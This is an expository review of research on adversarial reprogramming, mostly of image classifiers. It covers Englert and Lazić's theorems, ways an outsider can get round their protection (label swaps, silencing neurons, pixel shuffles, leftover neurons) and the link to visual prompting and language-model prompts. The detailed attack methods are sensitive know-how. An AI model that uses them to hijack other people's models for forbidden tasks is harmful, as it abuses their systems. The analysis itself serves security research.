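Blending generally worked better. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent for v ≈ 0.046, where the image is only faintly visible. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of ten kinds of clothing, and Kuzushiji-MNIST contains ten classes of handwritten Japanese characters.

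| Untrained source network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.8 | 77.0 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.1 | 76.2 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-101V2 | 90.9 | 76.3 | 62.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-50V2 | 88.8 | 77.2 | 60.0 |
| ResNet-152V2 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |

All of these accuracies are far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten answers. The Japanese characters were clearly harder, and the deepest network, ResNet-152V2, did worst on every data set. Its results on MNIST also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 10 points across runs. Depth alone does not explain the differences, since ResNet-101V2 did slightly better on MNIST than the shallower ResNet-50V2. Englert and Lazić left the cause open.

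Accuracy depended heavily on the weight of the image, v. At v ≈ 0.001, the image was too faint and MNIST accuracy was between 10% and 13% on all six networks. At v ≈ 0.46, accuracy had fallen to between 24% and 65% on five of the six, presumably because the program was too weak to control them, but EfficientNet-B0 reached 95.1%, about as good as the weakest trained network of 2018. Changing v is comparable to changing the radius ρ in the theory, where inputs that are too long switch the unhelpful neurons back on.

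The frames gave lower and less reliable results. With an image about a tenth as wide as the program, close to the 2018 proportions, the average accuracy on MNIST was 77.3% for Inception-v3, 78.3% for ResNet-101V2 and 33.6% for ResNet-152V2. Each was more than 20 points above the 2018 score of the corresponding untrained network. ResNet-50V2 reached 77.1%, below the 2018 score of 93.3%. The optimisers and other details also differed between the two years' experiments.

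Some low averages include successful runs. With a frame and an image almost half as wide as the program, EfficientNet-B0 averaged 51.5% with a standard deviation of 45 points. Englert and Lazić explain that, where the spread is this large, some runs produced a working program and others produced nothing useful. They did not investigate what separates the two groups.

### What the results overturned

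The results for all six architectures contradict the earlier view that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks. One of the six, EfficientNet-B0, belongs to the same family as one of the two untrained networks that Zheng and colleagues had tested.

The results also weaken the claim that a network's original task is important for reprogramming. An untrained network has no original task, so reprogramming a network to classify digits cannot require that it first be trained on photographs. Training may still help, since the trained networks of 2018 classified at least 95% of MNIST digits correctly and most of the untrained ones fell a few points short, even at their best settings. Englert and Lazić concluded only that training "may be less important than previously thought". They tested no trained networks, so they could not measure training's contribution directly.

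An outsider can reprogram a random network even though it has learned no patterns from training data. A popular explanation of adversarial examples is therefore also incomplete for reprogramming. According to that explanation, networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns in the training data that are useful for prediction but easy for an attacker to manipulate. Since untrained networks are already vulnerable, any protection against reprogramming has to come from what training does to the weights.

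## Training on orthogonally separable data can block reprogramming, 2022

Englert and Lazić also proved that the same kind of two-layer ReLU network, after long training on orthogonally separable data, approaches a network whose output depends on an input only through two numbers. An additive program can shift these numbers but cannot change how the network computes them. For many new tasks, the two numbers contain too little information for a good answer, however wide the network is.

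### The starting weights

The training method is gradient flow on either the logistic loss or the exponential loss, which is e^(−m) for an example with margin m. The network can have any width, so the condition from the random case that there be no more neurons than input coordinates no longer applies. Besides orthogonal separability, Englert and Lazić need two conditions on the starting weights:

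- Balanced, as for Phuong and Lampert: |aⱼ| equals the length of wⱼ for every neuron and is not zero. Gradient flow also keeps the sign of aⱼ fixed, so a positive neuron stays positive.
- Live: at least one positive neuron is active for at least one positive training input, and at least one negative neuron is active for at least one negative input.

At a random start, at least one neuron is almost always positive and active for a given positive input. If the directions and signs of the weights are random, each neuron has a one in four chance of being both, so the chance that none of 100 neurons is both is about 3 in 10 trillion.

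The balance condition is more restrictive. For example, the random networks in the previous section are not balanced, because their output weights are 1/√k in size while their input weights have a length of about 1.

### Why training gets every example right

Lyu and Li's theorem about where the weights end up applies only once the total training loss is below a threshold (ln 2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the exponential loss), and they had to assume that training reaches this point. Englert and Lazić prove in Theorem 2 that, on orthogonally separable data, training gets below the threshold from any balanced and live initialization.

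The proof is easier to follow if every negative input is replaced by its opposite. Write zᵢ for xᵢ if the input is positive and for −xᵢ if it is negative. Orthogonal separability then means that zᵢ·zₖ is never negative, for any pair of training examples. Under gradient flow, the input weights of neuron j move with the velocity

aⱼ · (sum of gᵢzᵢ over the inputs that activate neuron j)

where gᵢ is the steepness of the loss on example i. It is always positive and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

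For a positive neuron, the inner product wⱼ·zₖ therefore changes at a rate of aⱼ times a sum of nonnegative terms gᵢ(zᵢ·zₖ). So the neuron's response never falls on a positive input and never rises on a negative one. Phuong and Lampert also used this one-way movement, but they relied on tiny starting weights to sort the neurons into two groups first, a step that Englert and Lazić do not need.

They use the one-way movement to show that for every training input, some neuron's response grows without bound. For the positive class, the live neuron's response to some positive input x starts above zero and cannot fall, so the length of its input weight vector stays above some fixed positive value. Because the neuron is balanced, its output weight does too. Training on x then keeps raising the neuron's response to x at a rate of at least g·a·‖x‖². This growth could slow to zero only if g approached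 zero, which requires the network's output on x to grow without bound. Whether or not g approaches zero, the weights of some positive neuron grow without bound.

The weights of this growing neuron are its starting weights, plus a combination of positive inputs, minus a combination of negative inputs. The coefficients in both combinations never shrink. If the negative part kept growing, it would lower the neuron's response to every negative input until none of them activated it. Negative inputs would then have no effect on the neuron, so the negative part would stop growing. The positive part therefore grows without bound. Since all positive inputs have positive inner products with each other, the neuron's response to each of them goes to infinity.

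It remains to show that the loss becomes small. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of all the weights together. The squared speed of one neuron's input weights is a sum over pairs of training examples, and again no term is negative. Dropping the terms that mix two different examples leaves at least aⱼ²gᵢ²‖xᵢ‖² for each input i that activates the neuron. Eventually every input activates some neuron for which |aⱼ| is at least 1/‖xᵢ‖, and from then on the loss falls at a rate of at least

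g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²

The loss can't go below zero, so this sum can't stay above any fixed positive number forever. At some point all the gᵢ are tiny at once, so all the margins are large and the total loss is below the threshold.

For the exponential loss, gᵢ equals the loss on example i, and a short calculation shows that with n examples, this last stage takes at most n units of training time. The proof does not limit how long the earlier stages take.

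### Two directions from any balanced, live start

Once the loss is below the threshold, the results of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky apply, so the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the margin problem. On orthogonally separable data, all KKT points compute the same function.

At a KKT point, the input weights of neuron j equal aⱼ times a weighted sum of zᵢ over the inputs that activate it. Suppose a negative input xₖ contributed to a positive neuron. Every term in the inner product wⱼ·xₖ would then be zero or negative, and the term from xₖ itself would be strictly negative. So xₖ would not activate the neuron, which contradicts the assumption that it contributed. A nonzero positive neuron is therefore a combination of positive inputs only, so it is active on all of them. The weights in the sum are the same for every neuron, so all the positive neurons point in the same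 direction. On the positive class, the network is then a linear model, whose margin problem has only one KKT point, the maximum-margin vector v₁. The same argument gives v₋₁ for the negative neurons.

This leads to Corollary 3. From any balanced and live start, every neuron meets one of the three fates that Phuong and Lampert described: it aligns with v₁, aligns with v₋₁ or becomes negligible. Up to a positive factor, the limit network is

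N(x) = max(0, v₁·x) − max(0, v₋₁·x)

The table compares the conditions with those of Phuong and Lampert (2021) and those of a later theorem in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025), which gives the same two directions.

| Condition | 2021 | 2022 | 2025, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | balanced, very small | balanced, any size | balanced, very small |
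| Support examples | those of each class span the input space | none | none |
| Inner products between classes | zero or less | zero or less | less than zero |
| Loss | logistic | logistic or exponential | logistic or exponential |

Dropping the condition on support examples makes a large practical difference. For images with 784 pixels, the 2021 theorem required at least 784 support examples in each class, whereas Corollary 3 applies even to a training set with one image per class. In that case, each maximum-margin vector is the image x divided by ‖x‖². Unlike the 2021 theorem, Corollary 3 also holds for every orthogonally separable data set and every balanced, live start.

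More surprisingly, the starting weights can have any size. Phuong and Lampert had relied on small starting weights to let the neurons gather around the right directions early on. Englert and Lazić's proof doesn't need this, because the neurons that matter grow without limit and their starting weights eventually become negligible.

The 2025 theorem needs stricter conditions for more than two classes. With three classes and inputs of equal length, any two inputs from different classes must be more than 109° apart, compared with just over 90° for two classes. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* describes the stricter condition as a limitation of the proof and probably unnecessary in practice. When the condition holds, the neurons align with one maximum-margin vector per class, so the limit network's output depends on one number per class. With ten classes and 784 pixels,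 those ten numbers would still contain only a small part of the information in an image.

### Why a program can only move a threshold

When an outsider adds a program p to an input x, the two numbers that determine the output of the two-class limit network become

v₁·p + v₁·x and v₋₁·p + v₋₁·x

The program may have hundreds of adjustable entries, but it affects the limit network's output only through two quantities, v₁·p and v₋₁·p. All the positive neurons in this network point the same way, so a program that silences one of them on some input silences them all. In the random network, a program could shift each neuron separately and so silence exactly the unhelpful ones.

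The output is the difference max(0, a) − max(0, b), where a and b are the two shifted numbers. It can be positive only if a is larger than b, and negative only if a is smaller. Whenever the output is not zero, its sign is therefore the sign of

(v₁ − v₋₁)·(p + x) = s·p + s·x

where s = v₁ − v₋₁ is the separating direction. As in any linear model, the program can only move the threshold and has no influence on s·x. If both a and b are zero or less, the output is zero and gives neither answer. The outsider gains nothing from this if the label mapping only uses the sign.

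For the four training points of the earlier example, s is (4/3, 1/3). The values of s·x for the four two-pixel images from the introduction are 5/3 for (1, 1), 1 for (1, −1), −1 for (−1, 1) and −5/3 for (−1, −1). A threshold at zero separates the images whose first pixel is light from the others. No threshold can do this for the second pixel, because the value for (1, −1), where that pixel is dark, lies between the values for (1, 1) and (−1, 1), where it is light. The four images can be divided into "yes" and "no" in 16 ways. An outsider who can choose the threshold and swap the labels can get 8 of them, and one who could also choose the weights of the linear model could get 14.

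### The bound on accuracy

Proposition 4 turns this into a limit on how well any program can do on a Bernoulli task, in which the inputs are noisy copies of a picture φ and its negative. With two classes, there are only two possible label mappings. The mapping m = 1 reads a positive output as class 1, and m = −1 reads it as class −1. Let θ be the angle between s and φ. If m·cos θ is negative, then for every program p

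accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · exp(−2dτ² cos²θ)

To see why, suppose m = 1 and cos θ is negative. Inputs of class 1 then tend to have a negative s·x and those of class −1 a positive one, so the network tends to misclassify both. If the program's contribution s·p is zero or negative, the network can get an input of class 1 right only if s·x is positive. Since s·x is a sum of d independent terms with a negative average, a standard inequality limits the probability that it is positive to exp(−2dτ² cos²θ). The network therefore misclassifies nearly all of class 1, and its accuracy is barely above one half even if it gets all of class −1 right. If s·p is positive instead, the network misclassifies nearly all of class −1 by the same argument.

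The bound does not include input length or network width. A larger τ makes the bound stricter, so reprogramming fails more completely on tasks with less noise. When the labels are reversed, less noise makes the network misclassify more inputs.

Englert and Lazić summarise the result as showing that the accuracy tends to ½ if the difficulty 1/τ grows more slowly than √d. They point out that this covers a wider range of tasks than the results of Schmidt and colleagues, which require 1/τ to grow no faster than the fourth root of d. But their summary leaves out the angle θ. The bound approaches ½ only if dτ² cos²θ grows without limit, and for most directions φ in a high-dimensional space, cos θ shrinks too quickly for this to happen as the number of coordinates increases.

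For any given φ with a nonzero cosine, the condition m·cos θ < 0 holds for only one of the two label mappings, and the proposition sets no limit on accuracy with the other. Englert and Lazić correctly write that an outsider can't fix the failure by choosing a different mapping "in advance", since either mapping fails on some tasks in about half of all directions. But an outsider normally knows the new task before choosing the mapping. In the limit network, unlike in the experiments of 2018, a program cannot make up for a bad pairing of old and new labels.

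Englert and Lazić are suitably cautious in their abstract, writing that training "can cause" reprogramming to fail. They left it to future work to check whether long training has this effect in practice.

They also proved a version for Gaussian tasks with noise of standard deviation σ. The condition on m is the same and the bound is

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · exp(−ρ² cos²θ / 2σ²)

### An example with 784 pixels

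Englert and Lazić give no numerical example of the bound, so the figures below are not theirs. Some follow directly from Proposition 4, and the others come from treating s·x as normally distributed, which is reasonable if s is spread over many coordinates.

Take d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, and τ = 0.2, so that each pixel flips with probability 30%. Someone who knows φ can solve this task almost perfectly. On average, 549 of the 784 pixels agree with the picture of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 13, so the number almost never falls below half.

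Suppose an outsider wants the limit network to do the task, and the cosine between s and φ is −0.5. With the mapping m = 1, the exponent in Proposition 4 is −2 · 784 · 0.04 · 0.25 = −15.68. The bound is 50.00001%, so no program does noticeably better than guessing. If the outsider swaps the labels, a program that leaves the threshold at zero is right on all but about one input in two billion. The protection in this case came entirely from the choice of label mapping.

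A cosine of −0.5 is very unusual, however. If φ is a randomly chosen corner of the hypercube, its cosine with s is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 1/28 for 784 pixels. About 1 random direction in 200 has a cosine larger than 0.1 in size. For smaller cosines, the bound itself becomes weak. With a cosine of 1/28 and the worse mapping, it is

½ + ½ · exp(−0.08) ≈ 96%

Taken alone, this would suggest that the limit network offers almost no protection on a typical task. But 96% is only an upper limit, and the actual accuracy is much lower. With the better mapping and the threshold at zero, the normal approximation gives an accuracy of

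Φ(2τ · |cos θ| · √d / √(1 − 4τ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The fraction is the distance of each class's average from the threshold, measured in standard deviations of s·x. It comes to 0.4/0.917 ≈ 0.44 for a cosine of 1/28, which gives an accuracy of about 67%. No other threshold does better.

| Size of the cosine | Proposition 4, worse mapping | Best program, worse mapping | Best program, better mapping |
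|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at most 50.00001% | about 50% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | at most 77% | about 50% | about 89% |
| 1/28 | at most 96% | about 50% | about 67% |

Over all random directions, the best program with the better mapping averages about 63%, and only about 1 direction in 300 allows more than 90%. These results don't depend much on the assumption that s is spread out. If s had only one nonzero coordinate, the network's output would depend on a single pixel, and the accuracy would be 70% because that pixel agrees with the picture of the correct class 70% of the time. For Gaussian tasks the formula is exact and gives similar results. If the class centres are 12 standard deviations from zero, a classifier given φ makes practically no mistakes, but the best program on the limit network again reaches only 67% at a cosine of 1/28.

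More pixels would not help the outsider, because the typical cosine shrinks like 1/√d, which exactly cancels the factor √d in the formula. With τ = 0.2, the accuracy stays at about 67% in any number of dimensions. It doesn't fall to 50%, even though the difficulty meets Englert and Lazić's condition. In an untrained network, a program can use many random directions at once. By the estimate in the previous section, a random network with 100 neurons could reach about 95% on this task for any direction φ, if the pixels are 1 or −1.

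For a typical direction, swapping the labels therefore raises the outsider's best accuracy from about 50% to 67%. The outsider cannot gain the other 33 points with either mapping, because s·x retains very little of the image's information about φ·x. For most tasks of this kind, this loss of information protects the network more than the label condition in Proposition 4 does.

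## How far the protection reaches

Proposition 4 assumes that the attacker can only add a fixed pattern to the input and reads the sign of the output through a label mapping fixed in advance. It also assumes that the network is the limit of gradient flow on orthogonally separable data as training time goes to infinity. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter. Englert and Lazić did not work through the relaxed cases. Unless a source is named, the arguments and figures below are not theirs, but follow from the form of the limit network and the way gradient flow moves the weights.

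### Attackers with more freedom

In the earlier example with 784 pixels, choosing the label mapping after seeing the task raised the outsider's best accuracy from about 50% to 67% for a typical direction. The outsider can make this choice without knowing the angle θ, because testing one mapping on 50 labelled examples distinguishes 67% accuracy from 33% more than 99% of the time.

Another gap is that Englert and Lazić count an output of exactly zero as an error, but an outsider can use zero as an answer. One example uses the limit network for the four training points, with v₁ = (1/3, 1/3) and v₋₁ = (−1, 0), and a Gaussian task in the direction φ = (−1, 2)/√5. The class centres are 5φ and −5φ, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The separating direction s = (4/3, 1/3) has a cosine of about −0.22 with φ, so the Gaussian version of Proposition 4 applies if the outsider reads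 a positive output as class 1. With that reading, the proposition limits accuracy to 78%, and no program actually gets above 50%.

If the outsider adds p = (10, −10), the negative neurons receive −10 − x₁ (up to scale), which is practically never positive, so they stay off. The positive neurons receive (x₁ + x₂)/3, because the two entries of p cancel. The output is max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/3), which is positive for 94% of the inputs in class 1 and zero for 94% of those in class −1. The table compares the options.

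| What the outsider reads | Direction that decides | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the output, positive means class 1 | s | 50% |
| Sign of the output, labels swapped | s | 86% |
| Positive or zero, negative neurons silenced | v₁ | 94% |
| Negative or zero, positive neurons silenced | v₋₁ | 99% |

The outsider may not need to see scores. If the service assigns zero outputs to the negative class, the returned label is enough for the third row. Refusing to answer when the output is zero would not help, since the outsider can read a refusal as class −1.

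In higher dimensions this trick helps much less. With 784 pixels, v₁, v₋₁ and s all typically have a cosine of about 1/28 with φ, so none is much better than the others. An outsider who sees scores can submit each image twice, silencing a different group of neurons each time, to learn both v₁·x and v₋₁·x. At τ = 0.2, the best weighted sum of these two numbers raises the average accuracy over all directions from 63% to 70%. More queries with other additive programs would not help, because the limit network's output depends on the image only through these two numbers.

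An outsider who is not limited to adding p to the input can submit p − x instead of p + x. This reverses the sign of s·x, which has the same effect as swapping the labels. Proposition 4 would therefore give no protection against this change, even if the outsider could not change the label mapping.

A rotation of the input can defeat the protection completely. If the rotation turns φ into the direction of s, the network's output depends on φ·x, and the outsider can solve the task as well as anyone who knows φ. But the input mapping must compute φ·x to do this, so it has already done the classifying before the network receives the input, much as if the outsider had hidden a digit reader in the mapping.

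Shuffling the pixels is an intermediate case. It needs no arithmetic, and Elsayed and colleagues used it in 2018 to hide digits in photographs. If the picture φ has about as many light pixels as dark ones, each random shuffle gives it a new and roughly random angle to s. About 1 direction in 300 allows more than 90% accuracy, so the outsider can expect about three good shuffles in 1,000. Testing each of the 1,000 on 100 labelled images takes 100,000 queries. For a Bernoulli task this would be pointless, since averaging y·x over the same 100 images gives a nearly perfect classifier without the network. Still, the result depends on restricting the attacker to additive programs, and a simple change to the input mapping gets around that restriction.

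### Networks that stop training

Corollary 3 describes the direction that the weights approach as training time goes to infinity. Training of any real network stops earlier, so the network still contains the neurons that are missing from the limit network. Englert and Lazić prove that the weights of each neuron either stay bounded or grow without limit. The bounded weights become negligible next to the growing ones but do not disappear. If a program silences all the neurons whose weights kept growing, the remaining neurons determine the sign of the output, however small their weights are.

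In the four-point network, the program (2, −6) has this effect. It makes v₁·p = −4/3 and v₋₁·p = −2, which is enough to keep both main groups off for all four two-pixel images. Suppose the network also has a leftover positive neuron in the direction (1, −5) and a leftover negative one in the direction (1, −3). No training input activates either of them. For an input z, let their contributions to the output be

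5k·max(0, z₁ − 5z₂) and −8k·max(0, z₁ − 3z₂)

where k is a tiny positive number. With z = p + x, both neurons are on for all four images, and their contributions add up to

−k(3x₁ + x₂)

This is negative when the first pixel is light and positive when it is dark, whereas the main groups give the opposite signs. The program has therefore swapped the labels by itself, which Proposition 4 rules out for the limit network. Further training doesn't change this, because the gradient for both leftover neurons is zero.

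With more pixels, leftover neurons can do more than swap labels. Suppose a network with 784 inputs and 100 neurons is trained on one image per class, and the two images are perpendicular, with pixels of 1 and −1. A positive neuron that does not respond to the positive image at the start never will, because moving it away from the negative image does not change its response to the positive one. The same is true of negative neurons with the images exchanged. About half of the neurons are therefore left over, with weights that are still almost random.

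The outsider can silence the trained neurons by subtracting both training images at about 18% of their strength. A second pattern, perpendicular to both images, can silence the unhelpful leftover neurons, as in an untrained network. Neither pattern has to be longer than the images. By the earlier estimate for random networks, the remaining neurons reach about 87% accuracy at τ = 0.2 in any direction φ, compared with an average of 63% for the limit network.

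This attack works only if some program can silence both main groups at once. Such a program exists unless v₁ and v₋₁ point in exactly opposite directions, as they do if the negative training image is the exact negative of the positive one. In that case there are also no leftover neurons, because a neuron that moves away from one image moves towards the other and eventually responds to it. For other data, the network's owner could delete every neuron that no training input activates. The outputs on the training data stay the same, and a program that silences both groups then produces only zeros.

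Corollary 3 also allows starting weights of any size, but large ones can make the training needed to get near the limit impractically long. In the example with two images, suppose each neuron starts with weights of length 1. About 25 positive neurons respond to the positive image. To come within 45° of v₁, each must gain a component of length 1 along the image. Its output weight is then about 1.4 because the weights stay balanced, and since the image has length 28, each neuron contributes about 40 to the output. Together they give a margin of nearly 1,000, which corresponds to a logistic loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁰. The loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so nobody could train for that long. If the starting weights are 100 times smaller, the same angle requires a margin of only 0.1, which is achievable in practice.

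Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that convergence can be very slow even with two neurons and two training inputs, −1 and 1. Their network is

max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

Treating the biases as weights on an extra coordinate turns the two inputs into (−1, 1) and (1, 1). These are perpendicular, so the data set is orthogonally separable. The weights converge in direction to (½, ½) for the first neuron and (−½, ½) for the second, which are the two maximum-margin vectors. The final boundary between the classes is at x = 0, halfway between the inputs.

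Smorodinsky and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size. They proved that for almost all starting weights with a loss below ½, the distance of the boundary from zero shrinks only like 1/log t. The boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like log t. For example, if w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.4, both biases are zero and the step size is 0.1, the numerator tends to 1.2. The boundary is exactly at zero before training, at about 0.09 after a million steps, and still at about 0.045 after a trillion. In simulations with a standard random start, the numerator settled above 1 in more than 10% of the successful runs. In those runs, getting within 0.01 of the final boundary would require a denominator of about 100, and so more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

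### Data and training methods outside the theorem

Ordinary images are rarely orthogonally separable. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, no inner product can be negative. Two images from different classes must then have an inner product of zero, which means they can't share any lit pixels, but almost any handwritten 3 and 8 would. Rescaling the pixels to the range from −1 to 1 doesn't help. If each digit lights a fifth of the 784 pixels, two digits differ in at most two fifths of them, so their inner product is at least about 157. Subtracting the average image from every picture would make many inner products negative. But orthogonal separability requires the right sign for every pair of images, so even two very different 4s would need a positive inner product. An owner who wants this geometry would probably have to design the inputs for it.

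Englert and Lazić left an experimental test of the protection to future work. Slow convergence would not rule out such a test on small networks. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) trained two-layer ReLU networks to a loss below 10⁻³⁰ by multiplying the learning rate by 1.1 every 100 iterations. An informative test would let the attacker choose the label mapping, since a program might fail only because the mapping was fixed. It would also compare networks with and without their leftover neurons.

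The data can be less restricted if the network uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) cites several papers that studied such networks on linearly separable data. Under some additional assumptions, gradient flow leads two-layer leaky-ReLU networks to a linear classifier. A program can then only move the threshold, and the trick with zero outputs doesn't work because a linear classifier has no region where its output is constantly zero. One of these results requires symmetric data, in which every input also appears negated with the opposite label. Englert and Lazić note that this result is fragile if the symmetry is not exact.

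Frei and colleagues studied ReLU networks on clustered data. Each class consists of one or more clusters, and the centres of different clusters are nearly perpendicular. The inner products between clusters can have either sign as long as they are small, so the data need not be orthogonally separable. The proofs use properties shared by all KKT points and do not follow the path of training. These properties are enough to show that the trained network does well on new data, but limiting what a program can do would require knowing the directions of the neurons.

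Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, consider data in K tight clusters whose centres are perpendicular and have length 1. They conjecture that long training of a wide network with small starting weights leads to nearly the same form as the limit network for orthogonally separable data. In this case, the direction v₁ is the sum of the positive cluster centres and v₋₁ is the sum of the negative ones. They support the conjecture with a preliminary analysis and experiments. If it is true, a program would face almost the same two-number limit on a more realistic kind of data.

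The protection also depends on the loss function and the optimiser. The theorems about KKT points assume a loss that keeps the weights growing. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) instead analyses the squared loss on high-dimensional data, for networks with one or two neurons. With this loss the weights can stop at a finite size, so the starting weights need not become negligible, and a program might exploit what remains of them. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam have a different implicit bias, which may invalidate guarantees derived from gradient flow. The experiment with Adam by Soudry and colleagues supports this warning.

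There is also some evidence that the KKT description is useful beyond the networks for which it has been proved. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses it for membership inference, or finding out whether a particular example was in the training data, and reports that the method also works on architectures the theory does not cover. It also shows that weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, leads to the same final equations. An owner who trains a network long enough to get close to a KKT point, hoping to prevent reprogramming, may also expose the training data, because the weights at such a point are a sum of contributions from individual training examples.

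### The conflict with ordinary robustness

The limit network's simple structure can make it easy to fool with ordinary adversarial examples. Suppose x is a positive support example, so that v₁·x = 1, and x is perpendicular to v₋₁. Moving x against the direction s by slightly more than 1/‖s‖ changes the network's answer. If each class contains many dissimilar inputs, v₁ and v₋₁ must be long to give all of them a margin of 1, so 1/‖s‖ is small. The same small change works for every such example.

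Vardi and colleagues proved a more general result for two-layer ReLU networks with biases. Their training inputs have length √d and small inner products with each other, and neither class is very small. The number of inputs, m, can be at most about a third of d divided by the largest inner product. Under these conditions, a single vector, up to sign, fools the network at every KKT point, and its length is at most a constant times √(d/m). The vector is a multiple of the sum of the positive inputs minus the sum of the negative ones. It depends only on the training data, so the same vector fools every network that gradient flow might reach on those data.

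Robust networks nevertheless exist for such data. Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d perpendicular inputs xⱼ, half of them in each class. In one network, neuron j has input weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. Each training input then activates only its own neuron, and changing an answer takes a perturbation of at least √d/2, or 14 for 784 pixels. In a second network, the weights are xⱼ/d and the biases are zero. This network gives the same outputs on the training data with smaller weights, which gradient flow favours. But each input lies on the boundary where all the other neurons switch on. A perturbation of length 2√2, or about 2.8, can therefore change the answer by slightly activating every neuron of the opposite class.

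The second network also shows that poor robustness does not imply protection against reprogramming. The weight vectors of its 784 neurons are mutually perpendicular, so a program can switch off any subset of the neurons.

In experiments, Vardi and colleagues exceeded the limit on the number of training examples, using up to d^1.5 random ones. At least 92% of the examples were within 10% of the smallest margin, and one small perturbation changed the answers for all of these. Networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons needed almost the same perturbation. Frei and colleagues then proved a similar result for new inputs from clustered data. In their setting, the training set can be much larger than the number of input coordinates, and one perturbation again works across different inputs and trained networks.

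Min and Vidal proposed changing the neurons so that training produces a robust network. Their "pReLU" neuron raises the positive part of the inner product of its input and weights to a power, then divides by a matching power of the length of its weight vector. This reduces its response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. They conjectured that with powers of 3 or somewhat higher, neurons align with individual cluster centres instead of the class sums. A network that uses only the two class sums can withstand perturbations of length up to about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters, or 0.1 with 100 clusters. One that uses all K cluster centres can withstand about 0.71. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow leads such networks to robust solutions on clustered data.

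However, this robust network would be much easier to reprogram. Suppose the neurons cube their positive inputs and a program shifts the input to one of them by a large amount c. For a small change u in the input, the neuron's output is

(c + u)³ ≈ c³ + 3c²u

The program therefore controls how heavily the network weighs each cluster direction. Doubling the shift quadruples the weight, and a negative shift switches the direction off. The program cannot change the sign of a weight, which is set by the cluster's class. For a random φ in the space spanned by the centres, about half of the directions have a useful sign. Using only these gives a cosine of about 0.71 with φ, compared with about 0.1 for the direction s in the two-direction network when K = 100. On a Gaussian task with class centres 5 standard deviations from zero, an outsider who sees scores could reach more than 99.9% accuracy on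 the robust network. On the two-direction network, the sign of the output gives about 69% even with the better label mapping.

The conflict disappears when each class consists of a single cluster. With K = 2, both networks withstand perturbations of about 0.71, and the ordinary ReLU network still has only two directions for a program to use. The example with the inputs −1 and 1 also has one cluster per class, and training there approaches the most robust boundary possible, but very slowly.

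## What an attacker can learn around a fixed model, 2022–2026

Englert and Lazić's theorems are about which programs exist for a network. An outsider also has to find a good program from a limited number of labelled examples, without knowing the rule behind the new task. In *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, Ye, Chen and Liu calculate how many examples this takes and how much error remains even with unlimited examples. Their results apply to anyone who reuses a fixed model, and by 2026 many of these people were not attackers.

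### From attack to everyday method

In computer vision, reprogramming is now often called visual prompting. *Model Reprogramming Demystified* (Chung, Fan and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as equivalent. It also cites work on reprogramming English language models to analyse protein sequences, and on reprogramming large language models to forecast time series.

Some newer work improves the label mapping. *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (2022) studies the mapping as a separate problem and describes the simplest method, random label mapping, which uses no knowledge of the source network. In *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024) drop the rule that each new label corresponds to exactly one source label. They use a matrix with an entry for each pair of source and new labels, based on how often the two occur together in the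 new task's examples. Suppose the network labels 40 digit images "tench", of which 30 are zeros and 10 are sixes. The label "tench" then maps to zero with 75% probability and to six with 25%. The network's labels change as the program improves, so the method keeps updating the matrix. Cai and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier label mappings on image classifiers and on CLIP, a model that links images and text.

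The choice of input mapping can matter even more. Chung and colleagues reprogrammed small networks, trained on ten ImageNet classes, to classify CIFAR-10 images of 24 × 24 pixels. The input mapping was either a frame with 1,344 adjustable numbers or a fully connected layer with more than 5 million. Accuracy was 38% to 48% with the fully connected layer but only 7% to 16% with the frame, where guessing would give 10%. The loss with the frame was as high as 26, whereas giving all ten classes equal probability yields a logarithmic loss of 2.3, so the optimisation had probably failed. Much larger source networks had reached 59% to 69% on CIFAR-10 with a frame in 2018.

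A text prompt for a language model is in many ways a program, because it is a fixed input that accompanies every new-task input, like the frame around a digit, and leaves the weights unchanged. If the user accepts only certain answer words and translates them into labels, that translation is a label mapping. But most prompts describe the task in words that the model has learned to act on, so they use an ability that the provider meant to offer. A prompt is closer to adversarial reprogramming if an automated search produced it and it makes the model do something the provider forbids. Language models usually answer in free text, while the theory of Ye, Chen and Liu assumes a fixed list of possible outputs.

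### Reaching labels and renaming them

Ye, Chen and Liu mainly consider an outsider who sees only the label that the source network returns. They divide the outsider's options into an input mapping, which determines the source label each new-task input receives, and a label mapping, which then renames those labels for the new task. If two inputs receive the same source label, any renaming gives them the same answer.

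With an additive program, the linear model always gives the two-pixel images from the introduction, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the same source label, so it can only produce the patterns "yes, yes" and "no, no". The two-neuron ReLU network can also produce "yes, no" and "no, yes", so it can produce all four patterns.

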